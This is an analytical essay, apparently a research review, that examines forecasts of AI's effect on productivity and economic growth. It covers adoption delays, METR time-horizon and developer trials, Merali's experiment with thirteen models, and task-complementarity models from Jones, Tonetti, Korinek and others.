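Forecasters have mostly assumed long delays. Cunningham (2025) notes in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* that Goldman Sachs expects a productivity boom about 20 years after a breakthrough, when half of businesses have adopted the technology, and that Aghion and Bunel put electricity's delay at about 30 years.

AI is easier to adopt than electricity was in some ways. Firms don't need to wait for power lines or put up new buildings, because chatbots run on the computers and internet connections they already have. A worker can also start using a chatbot without asking anyone. Use by individuals has spread fast, reaching about two in five American workers within three years of ChatGPT's release.

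This reply to the electricity comparison is weaker than it seems. Giving everyone a chatbot resembles replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor. If the large gains require new procedures, new divisions of work and perhaps new firms, cheap software removes only part of the delay. An insurer whose clerks draft letters twice as fast still has to decide who approves the letters, who is liable for mistakes and what the clerks should do with the time saved.

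Fast adoption also makes it harder to blame small productivity gains on a lack of users, especially for people who cite the number of users as proof that AI is useful. A lack of reorganisation could still explain the small gains, but nobody has measured how far reorganisation has progressed. The small time savings in Denmark give some reason to doubt that large gains will follow, although they date from ChatGPT's first two years.

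### What would refute a delay

Taken loosely, the delay hypothesis can explain any result, because rising productivity can be read as reorganisation paying off, and flat or falling productivity as firms still investing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a test, saying that a technology doesn't qualify as general purpose at a given time if investment in it doesn't lead firms to build economically significant hidden assets. But they measure hidden assets using share prices, so a stock market boom could let a weak technology pass the test.

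Comparing firms would be a better test. If the delay is real, firms that reorganised around AI in 2023 should become more productive than similar firms that waited. Among manufacturers, some difference in growth was visible within four years. If no such difference has appeared by 2030, the case for delay will be weak. Comparisons of industries are less decisive. EIG, an American think tank, compared changes in productivity growth with AI adoption by sector and got mixed results, while Çakır Melek and Miller found faster growth where adoption was higher. With a J-curve, heavy adopters could look less productive than others at first, so mixed early results are weak evidence either way.

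National data could test the more ambitious forecasts. Goldman Sachs forecasts an extra 1.5 points of growth a year, but only after widespread adoption, so its forecast has no fixed date. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by about six points a year, it will pass one half around 2031, and an effect of that size should become visible about three years later. If growth is still ordinary in the mid-2030s despite that adoption, the forecast will have failed. Arnon expects AI's largest contribution in 2032, but that peak of 0.2 points is too small to confirm or refute with national data.

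Some technologies never deliver the later rise in productivity. Historians write about steam, electricity and computers because these eventually raised productivity, so a list of famous delays is a biased sample. In the 1950s some enthusiasts expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free, but it did not. Supersonic airliners carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, when airlines stopped flying them. Anyone who saw small early gains from these technologies and expected large ones later, because that had happened with the electric motor, would have been wrong.

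Even the J-curve paper doesn't show the delay ending. In its 2018 calculations, software began to depress measured productivity noticeably in the 1990s, and the gap between measured and corrected productivity was still growing more than twenty years later. The delay may have lasted this long because software kept improving, so firms kept investing in it. AI is improving too, so its measured gains could stay below its true gains for just as long.

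### How much a delay can explain

A delay spreads a gain over more years but doesn't make it larger. Tom Cunningham calculates that if AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth while it spreads over 20 years, the total gain is only about 10 percent (1.005 to the twentieth power is 1.105). He finds that hard to reconcile with human-level AI, which should be worth far more than a tenth of output.

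One can object that technologies rarely spread evenly. They usually start slowly, speed up and then level off. If G is the total gain and p is the share of it that firms have already realised, a standard curve of this kind gives

gain per year = k × p × (1 − p) × G.

When p takes 20 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, k is about 0.22. If AI adds half a point a year to growth when p is 10 percent, the total gain would be about 25 percent, and growth would peak at 1.4 points above its old rate. This loosens Cunningham's limit considerably, but it still implies a decade or two of faster growth, not explosive growth.

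The gains measured so far imply even less. Furman credits AI with a total gain of about half a percent. If firms have realised a fifth of what present AI can do for them, the full gain is 2.5 percent, and if they have realised a twentieth, it is 10 percent. For the full gain to be 50 percent, they could have realised only a hundredth of it so far. That is hard to believe when so many workers already use AI, though it is more plausible if most of the value depends on reorganisation that has barely begun. Hidden investment could also mean that the true gain so far is 1 percent or more, which would at least double these totals.

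Premise 2 is therefore probably false as stated, because some of the gains from present AI are still to come. Correcting it raises the expected gain from a fraction of a percent to several percent, perhaps 10 percent or more. A delay could make Acemoglu's forecast look much too low within twenty years, but growth of 30 percent a year would require far more capable systems than those firms are now learning to use.

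## Whether present systems show what later ones can do

Premise 3 is that later AI will do roughly the same tasks as present AI, at roughly similar savings, which rules out far more capable systems. Most studies of AI's economic effects can't test this premise because each covers only the systems available at one time.

### Erdil's case against extrapolation

Ege Erdil distinguishes two ways of forecasting AI. Forecasters can extrapolate from what AI does now and how fast it has improved, or they can estimate how hard a task is in principle, for example from the computing power the human brain needs for it. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but he thinks it fails badly for tasks AI can't do at all. He expects most future economic gains to come from the tasks AI can't yet do.

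He therefore calls Acemoglu's estimate reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs [large language models], but better", but he expects a different technology in ten years. The difference matters because, if AI made the same saving on every task, four-fifths of the gain would come from work that Acemoglu doesn't count as exposed to AI. Acemoglu's formula can't show whether AI will ever do that work.

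Erdil supports his argument with two forecasts that went wrong. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out as rules, so they would do best where success is easy to specify and measure. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, overturned this within a decade. Language models now do many tasks that nobody has written rules for.

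The other forecast comes from economists who called AI systems "prediction machines" and expected AI mainly to make prediction cheap. That described the systems of 2012 to 2019 well, since most of them learned from labelled examples to classify or predict things. Chatbots also work by prediction, because they generate text by predicting what comes next, but someone who thought of AI as a cheap way to forecast sales would hardly have expected it to write software. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's important abilities likewise included no programming, mathematics or image generation.

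These cases show that people are bad at guessing which tasks AI will learn next, but not that extrapolation always makes the economic effect look too small. Frey and Osborne judged 47 percent of American jobs to be at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two, and automation on that scale hasn't happened yet. Other forecasters have also overestimated AI's abilities. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but radiologists are still in demand. Listing only the abilities that forecasters missed leaves out these cases, just as listing only the technologies whose gains came late leaves out those whose gains didn't.

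### Forecasting from the brain

Erdil's alternative starts from the fact that human brains can do the tasks in question. He measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and argues that four things should be enough to build a system that matches the brain at a cognitive task:

- about 10^15 FLOP per second to run it, a common estimate for the brain
- about 10^24 FLOP to train it, since a person lives for roughly a billion seconds by the age of 30
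- as much training data as a person takes in while growing up
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found with less than 10^45 FLOP of search

By his account, developers already have everything except the algorithm for most tasks. He puts the computing they have used so far at between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP and expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. Nobody knows how much the search for the algorithm will take, so he gives every tenfold increase between today's total and 10^45 the same chance of being the one that succeeds. Starting from 10^30, there are 15 such increases left, and a thousandfold rise covers three of them:

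3 / (45 − 30) = 20 percent.

Starting from 10^26 gives 16 percent. He halves the 20 percent to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal chances. The 10^45 figure is a physical upper limit on evolution's computing, not an estimate of what the search needed. If 10^36 were enough, the same calculation would give 50 percent. On the other hand, developers use much of their computing to train and run designs they already have, which may contribute little to finding a new one. The method also has almost no track record. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar reasoning to predict human-level AI for 2029, so his prediction can't be checked yet.

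Sceptics can fairly say that nothing constrains such a forecast. The calculation's only input about AI's performance is that AI has not yet matched the brain, so the result would be the same whether chatbots saved workers 3 percent of their time or 30. Small measured effects therefore don't count against the forecast, but AI's successes don't support it either. The calculation gives a reason not to dismiss human-level AI by 2030, but little reason to put its probability at 10 percent rather than 2 or 40.

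The order in which AI will learn tasks is a more testable part of the argument. Erdil expects scientific reasoning to come before physical skills, because evolution had much longer to improve human movement and perception. Eloundou and her co-authors, whose exposure ratings Acemoglu uses, found instead that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models. AI's progress in mathematics since then favours Erdil's view, though mathematical answers are unusually easy to check.

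### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Cunningham collected forecasts of AI's effect on yearly growth in November 2025. Most economists expected an extra 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, while most AI insiders expected 3 to 30. He concluded that the two groups disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress, and much less about economic questions such as how quickly firms will adopt it. Many economists treat AI as a one-time shock, a technology that arrives with fixed abilities and then spreads. Insiders expect AI's abilities to keep growing while it spreads.

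Several of the forecasts he lists fit this diagnosis. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's method to Europe, using his figures for exposure, profitable share and labour cost savings. They limited the forecast to five years because the method doesn't capture larger long-run transformations. A European Central Bank estimate for the euro area also uses Acemoglu's framework. Because several of the low forecasts share inputs from studies of early systems, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh instead assume that AI can do all work within 20 years, and their model gives growth of about 18 percent a year.

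The range is less extreme than it looks. The 18 percent figure depends on full automation, and the 30 percent figure comes from an Epoch AI model whose lead author is Erdil. He has said he doesn't expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey paper disputes Cunningham's diagnosis by name. Its researchers asked economists for growth forecasts under different scenarios for AI progress, then broke down the variance in the forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1 percent of the variance, while disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for only 0.3 percent. Nearly all of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

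The 0.3 percent is low partly because these economists expect AI progress to matter little for growth. Their median growth forecast is only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. If two economists differ by 10 percentage points on the chance of rapid progress, and both expect it to add 1 point to growth, their growth forecasts differ by 0.1 points. If both expect it to add 10 points, their forecasts differ by 1 point, and the resulting variance is a hundred times as large.

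Cunningham may therefore be right about why economists and AI insiders disagree, while the survey's findings may hold for disagreements among economists. But the survey's AI experts also forecast growth of only 3.7 percent for 2030 if progress is rapid, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that beliefs about AI explain all of the disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations, and that the survey prominently displayed historical growth rates, which may have kept answers close to those rates.

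### How far AI has moved since the studies

Much of the evidence on AI's effects is old, given how quickly the technology changes. The writing experiment used in Acemoglu's estimate tested the 2022 version of ChatGPT, and the Danish data on pay and hours end in December 2024. National productivity figures and American payroll records are up to date, but they reflect only what firms have done with AI so far.

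The best-known measure of the change since then comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert needs for it, before an AI model's chance of success falls to 50 percent. METR gives each model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

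chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them.

| Model | Date of release or test | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
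| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew more than 250-fold in three years, and recent estimates suggest that it doubles about every four months. At that rate, the newest models have a horizon eight times as long as models studied a year earlier, and 64 times as long as models studied two years earlier.

The individual values are much less certain than the trend. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks and over 3.5 hours after METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the larger set.

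Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth was easy, but this doesn't account for the gains since GPT-5, which are in the range where difficulty rises steadily with task length.

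Progress may even have sped up. METR examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Imas and the economist Luis Garicano find that larger spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

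### What the sceptics can answer

AI has improved most at tasks where success is easy to check. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and a computer can test thousands of programs or mathematical answers automatically. Nobody can test a business strategy this way when its results take five years to appear. Acemoglu expects tasks whose success is hard to check to remain hard for AI, and they make up much of the work it doesn't do yet.

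METR's newest tests support him so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tests models on skills used in AI research, and the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models lack judgement in late 2026, but not how fast their judgement is improving. AI also scored close to zero on many programming tasks a few years ago.

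Even on software, success in a test may not carry over to a job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. The human times METR uses come from skilled people who are new to the task, like freelancers on their first day. METR has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too badly written for a company to use.

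Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the charts with data on how AI companies use their own models. At Google, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. After Naam adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, the figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes. Estimates based on METR's measurements are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI.

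Much of this gap may come from whose time is measured. An expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires, so a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take one of METR's hires more than two and a half hours. If the full factor of ten applied, estimates would still be three to four times too high, which is equivalent to about eight months of progress at the recent pace. Naam's stronger objection is that the length of tasks AI can do at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Five months is a short period, and researchers may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. If the slow growth continues for another year, these explanations will become less convincing, and the charts will have been a poor guide to useful work.

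### Programmers with and without AI

A direct way to test whether better models make people more productive is to repeat the same experiment with newer ones. METR has tried this with experienced open-source developers. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), so it probably did slow them down, although they believed it had made them faster.

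METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the original group, the ratio of time needed with AI to time needed without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82 within about a year, a drop of 31 percent. Treated as independent, the two estimates differ by slightly more than twice their combined standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But only ten people came back, and practice with the tools may explain some of their improvement.

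The later trial probably understates the benefit. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long a single task had taken. METR considers the data an unreliable measure of the current effect and is redesigning the study. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) finds a speedup of 6 percent across the sample, and between about 5 and 25 percent depending on the context.

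The first trial is therefore weak evidence that AI slows programmers down today, though people still cite it as such. The follow-up is equally weak evidence for a boom. Developers who refuse to work without AI must think it helps them a lot, but the developers in the first trial thought so too, and they worked more slowly with it.

### One experiment with thirteen models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Ali Merali, 2025) avoids some of these problems by testing old and new models in the same experiment. Merali recruited over 500 managers, consultants and data analysts for tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a contract with a supplier. He randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results, and participants earned double pay for good work.

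Across all models, people with AI earned 81 percent more base pay per minute, which mostly measures speed. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. The cut was 10.7 percent a year for analysis and writing. For tasks that required several steps with other software, it was 4.8 percent, which could not be distinguished from zero. Participants used a plain chatbot without the tools of modern AI agents, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well current systems do these multi-step tasks.

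The 8 percent figure is also uncertain because it only just reaches statistical significance. Merali treats people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, so some of the apparent trend may come from the difference between having AI and not having it.

He also found that the best models, working alone, scored above 6 out of 7 for quality on analysis and writing, while unassisted people averaged 3.5. People with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. They improved the drafts of weak models and worsened those of the strongest. If this also happens in offices, measurements of people working with AI will miss much of the progress in the models, and gains could jump when firms let AI finish a task alone. But a report that impresses a grader may still contain a mistake that someone who knows the company would have caught.

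Merali concludes that AI could raise American productivity by about 20 percent over ten years. He starts from the 81 percent gain, lets task times fall by 8 percent a year, and uses the fifth year as the average for the decade:

1.813 / 0.92^5 − 1 ≈ 1.75.

Workers would be 175 percent more productive on exposed tasks. He multiplies this gain by an exposure of 19.9 percent and a labour share of 57 percent, which gives 19.9 percent. Unlike Acemoglu, he assumes that AI will be profitable for every exposed task.

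This estimate is too high even if the trend holds, because Hulten's theorem requires the fall in costs, not the rise in productivity. The two are nearly equal for small changes but not for large ones. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64 percent less time for each task, so the calculation should be

0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 ≈ 0.07.

The gain is then about 7 percent, or 8.5 percent in the standard model with Acemoglu's elasticity of 0.5. If AI is profitable for only 23 percent of the exposed tasks, as Acemoglu assumes, the simple formula gives 1.7 percent.

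### Whether the trend is fast

An improvement of 8 percent a year is fast for most technologies. It means about 8.7 percent more output per hour on the affected tasks, over four times the usual growth of American labour productivity. American workers used AI in 5.7 percent of their working hours in mid-2025. At that rate of use, better models alone would add about half a percentage point a year to labour productivity if all the saved time became output. That is seven times Acemoglu's yearly figure for TFP, but small enough to go unnoticed in the national statistics for years.

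At the same 8 percent a year, task times would take more than eight years to halve, while METR's time horizons double in four months. Both trends can hold because Merali's tasks were short enough for older models to help with, and people still had to read, decide and edit. If those steps take ten minutes of a 25-minute task, even an instant draft can't reduce the time by more than 60 percent. Longer horizons matter more for work that firms could hand over to AI completely, which almost none of the productivity experiments have measured.

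For programming, premise 3 already looks wrong. Models from 2026 complete software tasks that 2023 models could not, and programmers also seem to save more time in practice. For work that depends on judgement, the premise could still hold for a decade. A forecaster who treats either kind of work as typical of the whole economy makes the mistake Erdil describes.

Speeding up tasks that AI can already help with has a limited effect. If labour costs fell to zero on all of the exposed fifth of American work, Acemoglu's formula would give a total gain of 11 percent, and the standard model would give about 15 percent at his elasticity. For a much larger gain, AI would have to take over work outside that fifth, and testing newer models on the same office tasks can't show whether it will.

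## Whether output rises in proportion to what AI can do

Premise 4 is that output responds roughly in proportion to what AI can do. This is accurate for small changes but not for large ones. As AI gets better at tasks it already does, each halving of their cost raises output by a smaller percentage than the last, but as AI takes over additional tasks, each one adds more to output than the last.

### When tasks become free

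A simple model produces both results. Labour is the only input besides AI, workers move freely between tasks, and all tasks are equally important. Let s be the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which is below one here, so tasks need each other. If y is the amount done of each task and q stands for (1 − s)/s, output is

Y = [average of y^(−q) over all tasks]^(−1/q).

At s = 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, which depends mostly on the scarcest tasks. As s approaches zero, output approaches the amount of the scarcest task.

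Now let AI do a share f of the tasks for free.

1. Before AI, L workers spread evenly over the tasks. Each task gets L, and output is L.
2. The economy gets unlimited amounts of the free tasks, so y^(−q) is zero for them and they contribute nothing to the average.
3. The workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets L/(1 − f).
4. Output becomes [(1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^(−q)]^(−1/q), which simplifies to L × (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − s)).

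The last factor is the number by which AI multiplies output.

| Share of tasks that AI does for free | s near 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |

A law office can illustrate the column for s near zero. Suppose reviewing a contract takes ten steps of equal length, all of them necessary. If AI does five of the steps for free and the staff who did them move to the other five, the office reviews twice as many contracts. If those staff don't move, it reviews no more than before, because contracts pile up at the steps that still need people.

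Small early effects are compatible with very large later ones. At s = 0.5, freeing the first 5 percent of tasks raises output by 11 percent, while going from 90 to 95 percent quadruples it. Suppose AI progresses at a steady pace, freeing another 1 percent of all tasks every year. Output grows by 2 percent in the first year, by 4 percent in the year after AI reaches half of all tasks, and by 23 percent in the year after it reaches nine-tenths. Extrapolating from the early years would greatly underestimate later growth.

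The tasks AI cannot do also limit the gain until very few of them are left. If AI can do half of all tasks, output can at most quadruple at s = 0.5, however good AI becomes at that half. An economy growing 30 percent a year would reach that limit in a little over five years, and growth would then stop unless AI became able to do more tasks.

The model exaggerates the gains because it assumes that AI costs nothing and that every worker can do every job. Removing only the labour costs from the fifth of work that Acemoglu counts as exposed, while still paying for equipment and other inputs, raises output by about 15 percent at s = 0.5, compared with 56 percent in the table.

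### Where Hulten's formula fails

Hulten's formula is accurate for Acemoglu's small inputs, but not for a much larger change such as an 80 percent saving on half of all tasks.

| Method | 14.4% saving on 4.6% of tasks | 80% saving on 50% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's formula, saving as a share of cost | 0.66% | 40% |
| Exact gain, s near 0 | 0.67% | 67% |
| Exact gain, s = 0.5 | 0.69% | 91% |
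| Hulten's formula, saving in logarithms | 0.72% | 124% |

To get the exact figure, one calculates what a unit of output costs after the change. At s = 0.5 this is

(0.5 × 0.2^0.5 + 0.5)² ≈ 0.524

of the old cost. The same resources therefore produce 1/0.524 = 1.91 times as much.

If AI cuts the cost of half of all tasks by 80 percent, it frees 40 percent of the economy's resources. Output rises by more than 40 percent at any elasticity of substitution between tasks, because the freed resources go further now that half of all tasks are cheaper. Even if tasks can't replace one another at all, output rises by 1/0.6 − 1, or 67 percent.

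The logarithmic version instead overstates the gain, because it assumes that the cheaper tasks keep their share of spending. At s = 0.5 their share falls from 50 to 31 percent, so further savings on them matter less. If the cost of these tasks fell to zero, the exact gain would be 300 percent, whereas the first version would give 50 percent and the logarithmic version an infinite gain.

Economists who expect far more capable AI need to know how strongly tasks depend on one another, because they can't estimate its effect on output just by putting larger numbers into Acemoglu's formula.

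### Evidence that tasks hold each other back

A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a draft with preliminary numbers. Yet computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If the elasticity were above one, that share would have risen as computing got cheaper. The elasticity therefore seems to be below one, at least for computers, which need people to decide what to do with them. It is less clear whether it would stay below one for AI that makes such decisions itself.

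Jones and Tonetti set s at 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. These average 0.3 in one review of the literature and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in two other studies. They argue that the value for tasks must be lower than these estimates, because firms also respond to high wages by automating tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. The differences between the estimates matter because, when AI does 90 percent of tasks, output rises 27-fold at s = 0.3 and 100-fold at s = 0.5.

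Software development has bottlenecks outside coding, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and get customers to use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

A model with bottlenecks would predict roughly these numbers. If coding activity rises 2.8-fold and nothing else changes, releases rise by 30 percent when coding makes up 36 percent of the work behind a release at s = 0.5, or about half of it at s = 0.3. Both shares are plausible. But programmers may also be using AI to write a lot of code that nobody needs, which would produce the same pattern without any bottleneck. The lack of a rise in downloads fits either explanation.

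### How little free software would add

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI made some tasks free while the amount of work on all other tasks stayed the same. GDP would then rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − c))^(s/(1 − s)),

where c is the free tasks' share of GDP. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would add only 2 percent at s = 0.5 and less than 1 percent at s = 0.3. If AI did half of all paid work for free, about a third of GDP, the gain at s = 0.3 would be 19 percent (the draft gives 18).

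Jones's article for the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* gives a similar number. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor, reports that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones takes to be half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2. The two figures agree partly by coincidence, because the later one assumes that AI takes over more work but that bottlenecks are stronger.

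Both figures leave out what displaced workers would do next. In the first example, a third of GDP goes to capital, a third to cognitive workers and a third to other workers. If all the cognitive workers moved to the other jobs and did them equally well, the gain at s = 0.3 would be 48 percent instead of 19. If investment then raised the capital stock in step with output, the gain would reach about 170 percent. Accountants can't all become electricians or nurses, and the investment would take years, so 170 percent is unrealistic. Still, 19 percent is a short-run figure and a poor guide to how much free cognitive work would add to output after a few decades.

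### Why growth could speed up slowly

In their 2019 paper on AI and economic growth, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used bottlenecks to explain why automation hasn't accelerated growth. When machines make some goods cheap, spending shifts to the work that is still expensive, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. The economy can automate almost everything and still grow slowly, because the remaining tasks limit its growth.

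The simple model gives the same result. If AI or other machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a constant rate of about x/(1 − s). Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses automated 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year between 1950 and 2023. At s = 0.3, output would grow 2.4 percent a year, close to the 2.3 percent they find for the part of productivity growth that makes labour more effective.

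They also estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87 percent of TFP growth since then would not have happened. In their account, long-run growth comes from using machines for more tasks, and the bottlenecks soon limit the gains from better machines for the same tasks. Cheaper chatbots for the office work that chatbots already do would therefore add much less to growth than AI that can do new kinds of work.

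The result depends heavily on one shaky estimate of how fast tasks have been automated. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks and judge when machines took over each one. At the rate they estimated, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If the true rate was half as high, that difference falls to 0.1 points, and the calculation no longer shows that automation drove growth.

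Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation also helps produce new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. They run it with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

- If machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate.
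- If machines in every industry improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some necessary tasks always require people.

A month later, Jones (2026) presented somewhat higher numbers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, with growth in the fast case reaching 13 percent by 2040.

Infinite income is of course impossible. It means that the equations stop describing a real economy at some point before that date.

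Whether growth eventually explodes in this model depends on the strength of the feedback, which is roughly

(yearly growth in people's own productivity at tasks + x/(1 − s)) / yearly output growth.

Growth settles down if this number is below one and explodes if it is above one. The full calculation gives 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast case. With rounded inputs, the slow case gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 0.98, and raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 1.75 percent would push it just above one. The draft gives some reason to expect slow acceleration over the next few decades, but we can't tell from it whether an explosion follows.

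Early growth figures also could not show whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines can eventually do everything with one in which 3 percent of tasks always need people. In their slow case, the two growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

### Whether some work will always need people

Some models with much faster growth also assume that tasks complement each other. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing advances, machines can do harder tasks, and later growth depends on how hard the hardest tasks are.

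If there is no upper limit to how difficult tasks can be, machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, and output grows about 2 percent a year, according to Korinek's summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). If there is an upper limit, perhaps because the human brain has finite computing power, machines can eventually do every task. Korinek and Suh simulate this happening within 20 years and within 5, and find growth about ten times as fast as with no upper limit. In the simple model, f then reaches 100 percent and the formula no longer gives a finite answer.

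Nobody can tell from AI's present uses which of these cases is right, because those uses involve the easier tasks. Even if machines can do everything, societies may reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and priests. Korinek and Suh also find that scarce natural resources could slow growth and eventually stop it.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a related objection to Jones and Tonetti. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are no longer human labour. Its author expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

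That is too strong, since energy or minerals can also be bottlenecks, and a low elasticity makes any scarce input more of an obstacle. But the post is right that the date when machines can do general physical work matters more than the difference between 0.2 and 0.3. Jones and Tonetti suggest that calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building will need people for at least several decades. The 2030 forecast rests mainly on AI's progress at cognitive tasks, and the post gives little evidence that robots are improving as quickly. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because more than 20 years have passed since a famous driverless race in 2005.

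If AI can do nearly all work, growth can become very fast even without new inventions. The economy can then build more AI workers out of its own output, whereas it takes about two decades to raise a human one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate when this alone would produce growth of more than 30 percent a year. If the economy invests a share i of its output, an AI system that can replace one average worker must cost less than

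$150,000 × i^(10/7).

Hardware that matches the human brain's computing power would cost $15,000, according to an estimate based on chip prices and a common figure for the brain's computing power. At that cost, the economy would need to invest about 20 percent of its output, which is close to normal for Western countries.

This estimate depends on how much computing an AI worker would need, which is very uncertain. If each AI worker needed ten times as much computing at the same prices, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Falling chip prices would reduce that cost, while a shortage of chips or electricity would increase it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

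Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines these elements in one simulation. Investment pays for computing power and better software, which let AI do more tasks, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. To see which assumptions matter, users can change how strongly tasks depend on one another and how quickly firms can build up their equipment, and they can add a fixed resource such as land.

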